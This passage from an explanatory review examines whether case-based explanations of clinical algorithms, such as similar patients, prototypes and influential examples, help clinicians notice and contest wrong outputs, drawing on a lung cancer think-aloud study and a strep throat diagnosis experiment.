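# Case-based explanations of clinical algorithms and whether they help people contest the output

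## What case-based explanations are and what contesting an output means

A case-based explanation supports an algorithm's prediction by showing other cases, such as past patients or images. Suppose an oncologist opens the record of a man who has just had surgery for cancer. A risk calculator puts his chance of relapse at 80%. A panel beside the figure shows the five most similar earlier patients the software could find, with each patient's age, tumour size, disease stage and outcome. Four of the five relapsed. The oncologist can use the panel to judge how much weight to give the 80% when she decides whether to recommend chemotherapy.

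Many studies call case-based explanations "example-based". They come from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by looking up old ones. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the usual cycle, in which the program retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the new case for later. A panel of past patients generally covers only the retrieval, and the clinician has to do the reusing and revising.

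Case-based explanations seem to suit medicine. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on clinical interfaces in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, and they list comparing a patient with a cohort as an established convention among clinicians. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that typical cases appeal to clinicians because clinicians often recall such cases when making a judgement. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment on this point.

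*Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation, each with a question that a healthcare provider might ask. For case-based explanation, the question is "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" For statistical explanation, it is "What percentage of similar patients who received this treatment recovered?" The oncologist's panel can be read both ways, and it is easy to mistake five patients for a statistic. In the definition that Chari and colleagues adopt, prior cases provide "compelling support" for a system's conclusions. A clinician also needs to know when to reject a conclusion. A panel could in principle help her with that too, but how much it can help depends first on how the software picked the cases.

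### Three ways of choosing the cases

A similar-patient explanation shows the patients in a database who are closest to the new patient by some measure of distance. The software may compute this distance from recorded features, such as age and tumour size, or from an embedding, which is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a case. For scans and tissue slides, this technique is called content-based image retrieval, which means searching an archive for images that a model represents as similar to the new one.

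Retrieval of this kind can run alongside any model, so a retrieved neighbour may have played no part in the prediction. If a neural network computed the 80% and a separate search over raw features produced the panel, the panel describes the archive but gives little information about the network. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested for this problem in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They ranked all the training cases by their closeness to a new case, once with a trained network and once with an untrained network with random weights. The two networks process a case differently, so an explanation that depends on the network should give two different rankings. Distance between raw inputs failed the test because it doesn't use the network and so gives the same ranking both times. Euclidean distance in the network's last hidden layer, one step before the output, passed. Passing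 is a minimal requirement, since it shows that the choice of cases depends on the model somehow but not why the model gave its output.

Even when the distance comes from the model, a user may misread it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects that a person may think the model matched by colour when it matched them by shape. They also point out that where the archive is sparse, even the closest stored case can be far from the one being explained. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that, for nearest-neighbour explanations in general, a person cannot easily confirm that an example is the nearest without access to the whole set of stored examples.

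Whether the retrieved patients should agree with the prediction is a design choice that matters to anyone who wants to contest it. In *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, a similar example may carry the same prediction as the new case or a different one, while a typical example always carries the same one. Hanawa and colleagues propose a stricter "identical class test", which requires the top case to belong to the predicted class. They argue that users will find an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" nonsensical and may then ignore a sound model. On this test, where 1 means that the top case always matched, distance between raw inputs scored about 0.62 and their best method scored 0.996. The test is a reasonable standard if the aim is to make a correct prediction convincing. It works against a clinician who is checking a doubtful prediction,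 because it penalizes methods for putting first a very similar patient with the opposite outcome, who might have made her reconsider.

A prototype is a typical case, or part of an image, that a model has learned and compares with each new input. The word is also used more loosely for cases chosen to give an overview of the data. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes this way, without relying on the model, and that only some models are built on them. A model built on prototypes computes how similar a new input is to each one and combines the similarities into an output, so the cases take part in the prediction. In Bektaş and Gönen's survival example, a patient resembles one prototype who died early and another who survived for a moderate time, so the model predicts an intermediate risk. They recommend prototypes that correspond to real patients, so that a clinician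 can open the record. Deleting a prototype from a prototype-based model can change its predictions, whereas deleting a patient from a panel that a separate search produced cannot. The ambiguity about colour and shape remains, however, and the similarity that the model uses may rest on something no clinician would look at.

An influential example is a training case whose removal would change a given prediction the most. Retraining the model without each case in turn would take too much computation, so researchers use mathematical approximations. An influential example affected the output through the model's training, but it need not resemble the patient. Poché and colleagues explain that the standard approximation gives more influence to training cases that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate. In the identical class test, the plain version of this method scored only 0.37. A clinician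 who expects a similar case and gets an outlier may well be confused. Poché and colleagues judge influential examples to be more relevant to the model than similar ones but harder to interpret.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, define fidelity as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour. They found no methods for evaluating the fidelity of example-based explanations that accompany a separate model. They distinguish these explanations from cases where the model itself consists of examples. It is easiest to see what an objection can do in a model of that kind.

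### A nearest-neighbour score and an objection to it

A k-nearest-neighbour model stores past patients, finds the *k* patients closest to a new one, and counts. As *Computer Aided Diagnostic Support System for Skin Cancer*, a review of diagnostic algorithms, describes it, the probability of an outcome is simply the share of the *k* neighbours who had it. With *k* = 5 and four relapses:

risk = 4 / 5 = 80%

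Here the panel is the whole explanation and also the whole computation. The oncologist reads the five records and sees that two of the four patients who relapsed had a more advanced stage of disease than her patient has. She objects that they should not count. Three patients remain, two of whom relapsed:

risk = 2 / 3 = 67%

She accepts that the two patients relapsed, and she has no quarrel with the division. What she rejects is the judgement that they were similar to her patient, and that judgement is built into the distance. Suppose that the model uses age, tumour size and stage, with all differences in standardised units and a weight *w* for each feature:

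distance = √( *w*<sub>age</sub> · (difference in age)² + *w*<sub>size</sub> · (difference in size)² + *w*<sub>stage</sub> · (difference in stage)² )

Suppose one of the two disputed patients differs from the new patient by 0.1 in age, 0.2 in size and 1 in stage. Another patient, ranked sixth and so just outside the panel, differs by 0.5 in age and 0.4 in size and has the same stage. The weights for age and size are 1. If the weight for stage is 0, the disputed patient is at a distance of 0.22 and the sixth patient at 0.64. If the weight for stage is 1, the disputed patient's distance rises to 1.02 while the sixth patient's stays at 0.64, so the sixth patient is now closer. The objection therefore amounts to a proposal about *w*<sub>stage</sub>, since the records and outcomes are unchanged.

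The corrected score is not 67% either, because a model with a better distance would still use five neighbours and fill the two vacant places with the next closest patients at the right stage. If neither of them relapsed, the score would be 2 out of 5, or 40%. If one did, it would be 60%, and if both did, it would be 80% again. So the oncologist has good reason to distrust the original 80% and ask for a new search, but she does not yet have a new number. She also has to apply her criterion evenly. If the one patient who did not relapse had also been at a more advanced stage, she would have to exclude him too, because excluding only the inconvenient cases would be no better than the original error.

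The same objection has a different effect when a neural network produced the 80% and a separate search produced the panel. Removing two patients from the panel then doesn't change the score, because the network didn't use the panel to compute it. If the search used the network's own embedding, the mismatch shows that the network represents patients at different stages as nearly alike, which is some reason to suspect that it gives stage too little weight. If the search used raw features, the oncologist has found a fault in the panel but learned nothing about the network.

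### Justification, override and contestation

To justify an output is to give grounds for accepting it that another competent person could check. Markus and colleagues list justification as one reason to want explanations in health care, since clinicians have to defend their decisions to colleagues and patients. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of a risk-prediction tool in HIV care, takes a similar view and adds that clinicians must be able to justify such decisions to themselves. If all five neighbours had matched the patient in stage and tumour type, the oncologist could have told a colleague so, and the colleague could have looked up the five records. A good feeling about the software would not have justified accepting the output, because the colleague could not have checked it.

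Overriding an output means deciding against it, with or without a stated reason. Contesting it means objecting on stated grounds, in a way that can change the decision or the system. People often do both at once, but they can do either alone. An oncologist who closes the window and withholds chemotherapy has overridden the 80% without contesting it. If she reports the problem with stage but still gives chemotherapy while the hospital investigates, she has contested the score without overriding it. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a count of overrides includes people who were annoyed, in a hurry or wrong.

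Contesting an output can mean several things. The oncologist may reject one output for one patient, which takes a minute and has to happen before she decides. She may also try to get the system changed, for example by asking the developers to give more weight to stage. That would affect other patients too, so someone has to check that the change does not make other predictions worse. Or the patient may challenge the decision after it is made. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) distinguish contestation by experts from contestation by patients. They observe that work on "contestability by design" has mostly concerned professionals who challenge and improve a system before it is applied to anybody, and that this work does not settle what a person with a diagnosis may demand. They also hold that a bare right to say "I disagree" is "empty" unless the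 person can demand an adequate explanation. The patient has the most at stake but usually lacks the knowledge that let the oncologist spot the mismatch in stage, so a panel that serves her well may be of little use to him.

For an interface to support contestation, four things have to happen, and a failure at any of them can make the others worthless.

- *The user notices that an output is wrong.* A panel of reassuring lookalikes can make this harder, especially if the software shows only cases that agree with the prediction.
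- *The user states a relevant ground.* The ground has to bear on this output, as the remark about stage does. Ploug and Holm make the point for patients: contesting a diagnosis merely because the system might perform poorly does very little to identify what it should have taken into account.
- *The user decides better.* A clinician may have a respectable objection and still replace a good estimate with a worse one. If the two next patients at the right stage had both relapsed, 80% was the right answer for this model all along.
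- *The objection has an effect.* Somebody or something has to act on it, by running the search again, revising the treatment plan or changing the model.

### How experiments measure the effect on decisions

The simplest outcome is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well clinicians catch the AI's errors. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a clinician who accepts every output gets 80 right. So does a clinician who decides correctly in 68 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. The first clinician's accuracy is 100% when the AI is right and 0% when it is wrong, while the second's is 85% and 60%. Accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong bears most directly on contestation, but a study can report it only if the test set includes enough wrong outputs.

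Agreement with the AI is a still weaker measure, since a person can agree through independent judgement, deference or luck. To tell these apart, a study needs to record the user's own answer before the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that in 20 of them people answer first and may then revise. This design gives eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. Researchers have sorted these sequences in several ways, and the two most common appear below.

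| User's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrongly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly followed the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | wrongly followed the AI |
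| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own answer |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top and bottom rows show the problem with judging reliance by the final answer alone. A user who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice counts as overreliant, and a user who was right from the start gets credit for appropriate reliance even though the advice may have changed nothing. The right-hand column includes only the four cases in which only the user or only the AI was initially right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two ratios that researchers compute from these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the user switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong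 advice in which the user kept their answer. A user who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

Appropriate reliance, then, means following the output when it is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong or worse than one's own judgement. The wording with "better" and "worse" matters for estimates on a continuous scale, where hardly any answer is exactly right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, who studied estimates of gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced), therefore compare the model's error with the error of the user's own first estimate. Their measure of how far a person moves is the weight of advice:

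weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model outputs 214 days, and she settles on 209. The weight is (209 − 200) / (214 − 200) = 9/14, or about 0.64. A weight of 0 means that she did not move, 0.5 that she went halfway, and 1 that she adopted the model's figure. A negative weight means that she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means that she overshot it. When the initial estimate and the advice are almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless, so Nicolson and colleagues exclude cases where the two are less than a week apart.

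A high weight can reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance, depending on whether the model's estimate was closer to the true age than the sonographer's first estimate. If the true age was 210 days, her first estimate was off by 10 days and the model's by 4, so she was right to move towards the model. If the true age was 203 days, her estimate was off by 3 days and the model's by 11, so the same move, with the same weight of 0.64, was overreliance. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that the classification assesses whether moving towards the model was warranted, not whether the final estimate improved. With a true age of 208 days, a sonographer who moved from 200 past the model's 214 to 220 would count as relying appropriately, although her error had grown from 8 days to 12. It is therefore best to read the measure alongside the error itself.

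All of these measures assess the use of the AI as a whole. To find out what the cases contribute, a study also needs a prediction-only condition, in which users see the output without an explanation. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with a prediction and a panel of similar patients. If they also reach 80% with the prediction alone, the panel added nothing, and if they reach 85%, the panel lowered their accuracy. A study that compares only unaided clinicians with those who have both would show a ten-point gain either way. For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues tested clinicians first without AI, then with the prediction, and then with the prediction and its explanation. When stages come in a fixed order, however, later results may also reflect practice. Randomly assigning participants to separate groups avoids this problem.

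General research on reliance gives little reason to expect that showing cases will have a large effect. Raees and Papangelis cite three studies in listing example-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. But 20 of the 22 experiments in their review recruited lay people, who probably didn't know enough to object that a past patient's disease was at the wrong stage. Findings on clinicians are more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better than those who didn't at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links overreliance to explanations that users found highly reassuring.

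## Lung cancer relapse: showing the patients who influenced the prediction

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, recorded ten oncologists at a Spanish hospital thinking aloud as they looked at a case-based explanation for the first time. The explanation was part of a tool from CLARIFY, a European Union project on the follow-up of cancer patients. The tool estimates the probability that early-stage non-small-cell lung cancer will return after treatment, and shows two or three past patients beside that probability under the label "influential examples". Most of the oncologists found these patients confusing. The label may be part of the reason, because the tool did not choose the patients by measuring their influence.

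### The relapse model and its display

The developers selected 1,348 patients with early-stage disease from a dataset of 15,337 cancer patients. The records cover the tumour, symptoms, other illnesses, smoking and treatment. They turned the records into a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this patient has stage IB". They then trained a model called ComplEx-N3, which learns an embedding for every patient and characteristic and uses them to score how plausible a new statement is. It predicts relapse by scoring the statement that links the patient to relapse.

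The model was right for 68% of 200 patients held out of training. *Machine Learning-Assisted Recurrence Prediction for Early-Stage Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer Patients* (Janik, Torrente and colleagues, 2022) describes the model on a slightly larger cohort of 1,387. It also reports 76% accuracy for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on the same records in an ordinary table. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because half of the 200 test patients had relapsed, against 37% of the whole cohort. At either accuracy, an oncologist using the tool would often need to catch a wrong score.

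In an example from Janik and colleagues, the model puts a patient's risk at 31%, and the tool retrieves three past patients. A Venn diagram and a table then compare the patient with one of the three. Both are smokers aged 60 to 65 with stage IB adenocarcinoma and no spread to the lymph nodes. They differ in sex, tumour subtype, family history of cancer and type of operation. The display does not rank these characteristics, so the oncologist cannot tell from it whether the model gave more weight to the operation or to the family history.

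### How to measure the influence of one patient

The usual way to measure influence comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training patient counted slightly more. That estimate is then used to work out the effect of removing the patient, without retraining the model.

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the average loss over all *n* training patients is as small as possible. The loss for a patient measures how badly the model fits that patient's outcome. Each patient contributes 1/*n* of the average. If one patient *z* counts slightly more, the parameters that minimise the average shift a little, and so does the loss for the new patient. Koh and Liang express the effect as

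influence of *z* = − ∇L(new patient)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how much the loss for *z* would change with a small change in each parameter, so it describes how strongly *z* influences the parameters and in which direction. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(*z*) into a shift in the parameters, which is large in directions where the other patients' loss rises slowly. The gradient for the new patient, ∇L(new patient), then converts that shift into a change in the new patient's loss. The superscript ᵀ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

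Removing a patient means reducing that patient's weight by the full 1/*n* rather than increasing it, which reverses the sign and gives

change in loss if *z* is removed ≈ −(1/*n*) · influence of *z*

Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training patients, and predicts a 61% risk of relapse for a new patient. The new patient's gradient is 1.5, the gradient for training patient *z* is 2, and H is 0.5. The influence is −(1.5 × 2)/0.5 = −6, so removing *z* would raise the loss for the prediction "relapse" by about 0.006. With the usual logarithmic loss, the risk would fall from 61% to about 60.6%. If the model fitted *z* well and the gradient for *z* were only 0.1, the risk would stay very close to 61%. Even a patient with a large influence may therefore change a score very little when the model was trained on 1,000 patients.

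The formula contains no term for how alike two patients are, so a patient can score highly for other reasons. A patient whom the model fits badly has a large gradient, so outliers can dominate. A patient with a rare combination of traits can also have a large effect, because few others constrain the relevant parameters. A patient can even make the model less likely to predict the outcome that patient had. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they found a 7 that lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

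In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), the training example that most influenced a prediction of oedema (excess fluid) on a chest X-ray was a question about consolidation, a different finding. The attached report described congestion of the lung's blood vessels, which is closely related to oedema. A radiologist might work out the connection, but would probably not have picked this image as a match.

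Influence functions also only approximate the effect of removing a training case. Koh and Liang removed training images one at a time, retrained a simple model, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the approximation can be loose for a group of cases, so adding up the separate influences of three patients may not show the effect of removing all three. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024), a review, cites work that found influence functions unsuitable for explaining neural networks.

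### Similar patients under an "influential" label

The lung cancer tool takes its explanations from ExamplE rather than from this formula. Janik and Costabello (2022) introduced ExamplE, a heuristic that searches the model's embeddings, in *Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models with Influential Examples*. Janik and colleagues describe its results as "similar past patients in the model space", which makes them similar-patient explanations based on the model's own embedding, in the terms of the previous section. Janik and Costabello did test for influence, by removing the statements ExamplE retrieved and checking whether performance fell. ExamplE did better than the baselines on two public datasets. This is some evidence that closeness and influence are linked in those datasets, but it does not show that the three patients on an oncologist's screen had more influence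 on her patient's score than the other thousand patients.

The project's own descriptions merge similarity with influence. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Tool for Data Analysis and Prognosis in Cancer Patients*, another CLARIFY paper, refers to previous patients "with similar profiles that influence the prediction". Anjara and colleagues explain "influential examples" as patients with similar clinical characteristics. The confusion also appears outside the project, in *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models*, which describes the aim of influence functions as finding training points that are "closer" to the test data.

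Some methods also make influential cases look similar because they only consider similar cases. *Hippocrates* (2024), an open-source framework for building medical language models, computed influence only for the 1,000 training questions whose wording was most similar to the test questions. The most influential question in its illustration shared medical terms with the test question, but this method would have excluded a very influential question with different wording.

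### What the oncologists said

Anjara and colleagues invited 20 oncologists, of whom 11 agreed to take part, and later excluded one who had helped to develop the model. An oncologist outside the study chose two patients, one straightforward and one complex, and the researchers made a static mock-up of the display for each. After a short practice and a one-minute video about the tool's goals, each participant saw the score for the straightforward patient, then the same score with the examples, and finally the full display for the complex patient. The researchers asked no leading questions and let participants say whatever came to mind. Participants then answered five two-choice questions, such as whether the system was confusing, and said whether they would use it and recommend it.

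Two researchers each annotated half of the transcripts, agreed on a coding scheme with a senior colleague, and coded all the transcripts together. They grouped the comments into five themes: the gap between concept and execution, how well the display showed the model's process, credibility, usefulness, and the static nature of the score.

Seven of the ten oncologists said the examples confused or misled them when shown beside the score, and only three understood the approach. Five felt overwhelmed. Four said the system was useful as it stood, and three would have recommended it to a colleague. Six could not see it fitting into their working day, although four of them said they would use it if the developers changed it.

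The most consequential misunderstanding concerned how many patients the prediction was based on. The display gave the total, more than 1,000, but showed only a few patients, and some participants concluded that the model had compared their patient with those few alone. One objected that such a small sample could hardly support a prediction of relapse. That would be a good objection to a nearest-neighbour model with *k* = 2, but this model was trained on more than 1,000 patients, so an oncologist who rejected the score on this ground would be relying on a false premise.

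Other participants thought the table only repeated what they had entered in the patient's record, and they wanted to know which characteristics raised the risk. One complained that "cardiopathy" could mean a serious heart condition or a well-controlled arrhythmia, so a match on that word meant little. This is a useful criticism of the data, because the model can't distinguish conditions that share a code.

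The examples did help some participants. The score alone did not satisfy most participants, and one said that "only knowing the 61% is not enough". Another found the display clearer once it showed the other patients. Anjara and colleagues conclude that the examples gave some participants evidence that the score was based on data, but did not make them less confused. They also report that the oncologists liked the idea of decision support for lung cancer but doubted that this version could deliver it.

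### Objecting on the right ground

One oncologist came close to contesting the output. Looking at the complex patient, the oncologist said, "We can't compare these patients", because their treatment and surgery differed, and argued that their predictions should differ too. Whether this objection is relevant depends on how the software chose the past patient.

If the software chose patients by closeness in the embedding, as ExamplE does, the objection is relevant for the same reason as the earlier one about stage. If it had used influence functions, the objection would not be relevant, since a patient can influence a prediction without resembling the person it concerns. A better objection to an influential patient is that the record is wrong or should never have been in the training data. One patient in the cohort, for instance, has a recorded age of 118, which is almost certainly a mistake.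 Koh and Liang list finding such errors among the uses of influence functions. But to find one, an oncologist would have to check the record of a patient she doesn't know, and correcting it might barely change her own patient's score.

The label "influential" therefore encourages users to judge the cases by the wrong test. An oncologist who takes it literally may notice that a displayed patient had different surgery but dismiss this relevant mismatch, assuming the patient was shown for some other reason. If the display did show influential patients, an oncologist who expected similar ones would make the opposite mistake and reject a sound score because the cases looked too different.

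The study offers some evidence on the first two of the four requirements for contestation. At least one oncologist doubted an output and gave a relevant ground, but others gave a mistaken one, and the paper does not report whether either patient relapsed, so readers cannot tell whether the doubts were correct. It offers no evidence on the third requirement, because the oncologists made no treatment decisions. On the fourth, the mock-ups were static, so an objection could not trigger a new search or change a score. But the oncologists' comments did reach the developers, who learned of needs that months of earlier meetings had not revealed.

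### Proposed remedies

Anjara and colleagues recommend that the display show the size of the cohort, how the developers selected it and how accurate the model is. They also suggest showing the uncertainty of each score. These changes address the belief that the score rests on two patients. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* similarly wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the whole population used to train a model. Janik and colleagues propose letting doctors restrict the search, for example to patients with the same tumour stage and the same operation. That would answer the objection about surgery, but it would change which patients the system retrieves and not the score.

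Several oncologists wanted a calculator that showed how treatment would change the risk of relapse, and Anjara and colleagues suggest adding such what-if analyses. This model would be a poor basis for that calculator, because simply switching the treatment in the model's input could make chemotherapy appear to cause relapse. In the cohort that Janik and colleagues describe, 379 of the 697 patients who had chemotherapy relapsed (54%), compared with 138 of the other 690 (20%), probably because doctors gave chemotherapy to patients who were already at higher risk.

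### The limits of ten interviews

Ten volunteers from one department give only a rough idea of how common the confusion is. Even if they had been a random sample of oncologists, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. They also worked together and met regularly, and most spoke in a second language. They saw the tool for less than 20 minutes, without training, so some of the confusion might disappear with practice. The study had no comparison group that saw a different explanation, so it is unclear how much of the confusion came from showing past patients and how much from the unranked table and misleading label. Most importantly, an oncologist may find the examples baffling and still judge the risk well, or find them clear and follow a wrong score, so confusion is not a measure of how well oncologists decide.

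Nobody seems to have run the obvious follow-up, in which clinicians make decisions with patients chosen by a real influence calculation. Recent studies have tested other explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared feature scores, changes to the input that would alter the prediction, and if-then rules with 39 nurses and physicians, but did not include past cases. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports a study in which 20 oncologists assessed 100 lung cancer patients before and after seeing a model's output with feature scores. One lung cancer expert and one non-expert assessed each patient. Unlike the think-aloud study, this one recorded clinicians' judgements both before and after the advice, but it also left out past patients.

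## Strep throat and gestational diabetes: example patients as support for advice

The oncologists in the lung cancer study commented on example patients but made no decisions with them. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, by contrast, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 clinicians in the United States to diagnose sore throats from photographs with the help of an AI prediction. Clinicians who saw example patients beside the prediction agreed with it in 76% of cases, and those who saw a chart of contributing features agreed in 63%. The prediction was always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples would also have led clinicians to agree with a wrong one.

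### Diagnosing a sore throat from a photograph

Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics, which do nothing for a viral sore throat. Clinicians normally tell the two apart with a rapid antigen test or a throat culture, but neither is usually available in a remote consultation. Diagnosis by appearance is unreliable, and Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians identified strep throat correctly only slightly more than half the time.

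The participants were 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners who provided urgent or primary care by telehealth. Each assessed eight vignettes based on real emergency-department patients, with their age, sex and symptoms and a photograph of the throat. Four of the eight patients had strep throat. Some vignettes were deliberately hard because the throat looked typical of the wrong diagnosis. Participants judged each patient "positive" or "negative" for strep and then chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a strep test.

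For the first four patients, participants saw the modified Centor score. This standard rule adds up points for age, pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender lymph nodes in the neck, fever and the absence of a cough, and gives a likelihood of strep throat. For the other four they saw the AI's verdict, "positive" or "negative", together with one of three kinds of support, which the researchers assigned at random:

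- *Example patients* (43 participants). The display showed four earlier cases. Two looked like the current patient's throat and had the same result as the prediction, and two had the opposite result.
- *Feature contributions* (39 participants). A bar chart showed how far redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and "strawberry tongue" (a red, bumpy tongue) counted for or against strep throat.
- *Performance figures* (39 participants). The display gave the AI's general accuracy on several measures, next to the same measures for the rapid strep test.

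The study did not use a working model. The researchers wrote the predictions, set the performance figures at levels that clinicians would find acceptable, and picked the similar throats by eye. The two opposing examples did not have to resemble the current patient. Every positive prediction came with the same two negative examples, and every negative prediction came with the same two positive ones. The panel therefore included cases with the opposite result, but not very similar throats with the opposite result, which would be the most useful kind for a sceptical clinician.

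### Agreement when the advice is never wrong

The averages for each kind of support appear below. Sensitivity is the share of patients with strep throat whom participants called positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom they called negative.

| Support | Agreement with the advice | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of patients without strep for whom participants advised a test | Trust (out of 7) | Understanding (out of 7) |
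|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 4.95 | 5.20 |
| AI with example patients | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| AI with performance figures | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 4.65 | 4.68 |
| AI with feature contributions | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 4.62 | 4.97 |

Agreement was significantly higher with examples than with feature contributions (p = 0.004, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap), but not significantly higher than with performance figures.

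Every AI prediction was correct, so in the three AI groups the rate of agreement with the AI equals accuracy. Half of the patients had strep throat, so accuracy is also the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the examples group, that is (0.62 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.76, which means participants rejected correct advice in about a quarter of cases.

Nearly all of the examples' advantage over feature contributions came from patients who did not have strep throat. The examples group correctly ruled out strep in 90% of these patients, and the feature group in 65%. Each participant saw only two such patients with AI support, so the gap averages half a patient per participant. For patients who did have strep throat, the kind of support made almost no difference, and all three groups rejected roughly 40% of the correct positive predictions.

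The gap between the AI and the Centor score is much larger but harder to interpret. The score gave patients with strep throat an 11–17% likelihood of having it and the others 5–10%. Gomez and colleagues treated the higher range as advice to answer "positive". Yet answering "negative" at 17% is consistent with the score, since about five in six such patients would not have strep throat. A participant who called all four patients negative would have scored 50% on agreement, above the participants' average of 42%. The Centor vignettes also described different patients from the AI vignettes and always came first, so practice and difficulty may account for some of the gap. Comparisons between the three AI groups do not have these problems, because those participants saw the same four patients with randomly assigned support.

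Even so, the experiment cannot show that the examples helped, because no group saw the prediction alone. The closest comparison is the group shown performance figures, which contain nothing about the individual patient, and the examples group's seven-point lead over that group could be due to chance. The examples may have raised agreement, or the feature charts may have lowered it. Participants also saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so some of the agreement must come from clinicians who would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also excluded participants who never identified a case of strep throat, because they may not have been paying attention. This could have removed clinicians who rejected every positive prediction, although only five of the 126 eligible participants were excluded for any reason.

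Participants who agreed with the advice were not always ready to act on it. The examples group diagnosed strep throat in only 10% of the patients who did not have it but wanted a test for 40% of them, so in at least 30% of these cases a participant answered "negative" and still asked for a test. This may be ordinary caution, since a test is the usual way to confirm or rule out strep throat. Participants' diagnoses agreed most often with the AI when it came with examples, yet they rated their understanding of it lower than their understanding of the Centor score, with which they agreed least.

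### Why agreement is not the same as good judgement

If some of the advice is wrong, agreement and accuracy come apart. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

accuracy = *a* · *g*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *g*<sub>wrong</sub>)

Here *a* is the share of advice that is right, *g*<sub>right</sub> is how often clinicians agree with right advice, and *g*<sub>wrong</sub> is how often they agree with wrong advice. In the strep throat experiment all the advice was right (*a* = 1), so the second half of the formula was zero and *g*<sub>wrong</sub> remained unknown.

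Suppose the AI had been right for 80% of patients, and clinicians had agreed with it just as often when it was wrong. The examples group would have been right for 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.24, or about 66%, of patients and the feature group for about 58%, so the examples group's lead would have shrunk from 13 points to 8. Among the patients for whom the AI was wrong, the feature group would have done better, at 37% compared with 24%. If the AI had been right only half the time, both groups would have scored 50%.

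Suppose instead that the examples had helped clinicians notice errors, so that they agreed with only 30% of the wrong advice. Their overall accuracy would have been about 75%. The published agreement of 76% fits this possibility as well as the previous one. Gomez and colleagues recommend that future studies include AI errors.

### Gestational diabetes: one similar patient and some wrong advice

Researchers in Ireland had already included wrong advice in a 2022 experiment on gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that develops during pregnancy. They analysed online responses from 25 practitioners (19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives). A model trained on data from an Irish study of pregnant women classified women with a body mass index above 25 as at high or low risk. It used five facts from the first antenatal visit: family history of diabetes, age, weight, white cell count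 and how far the pregnancy had advanced.

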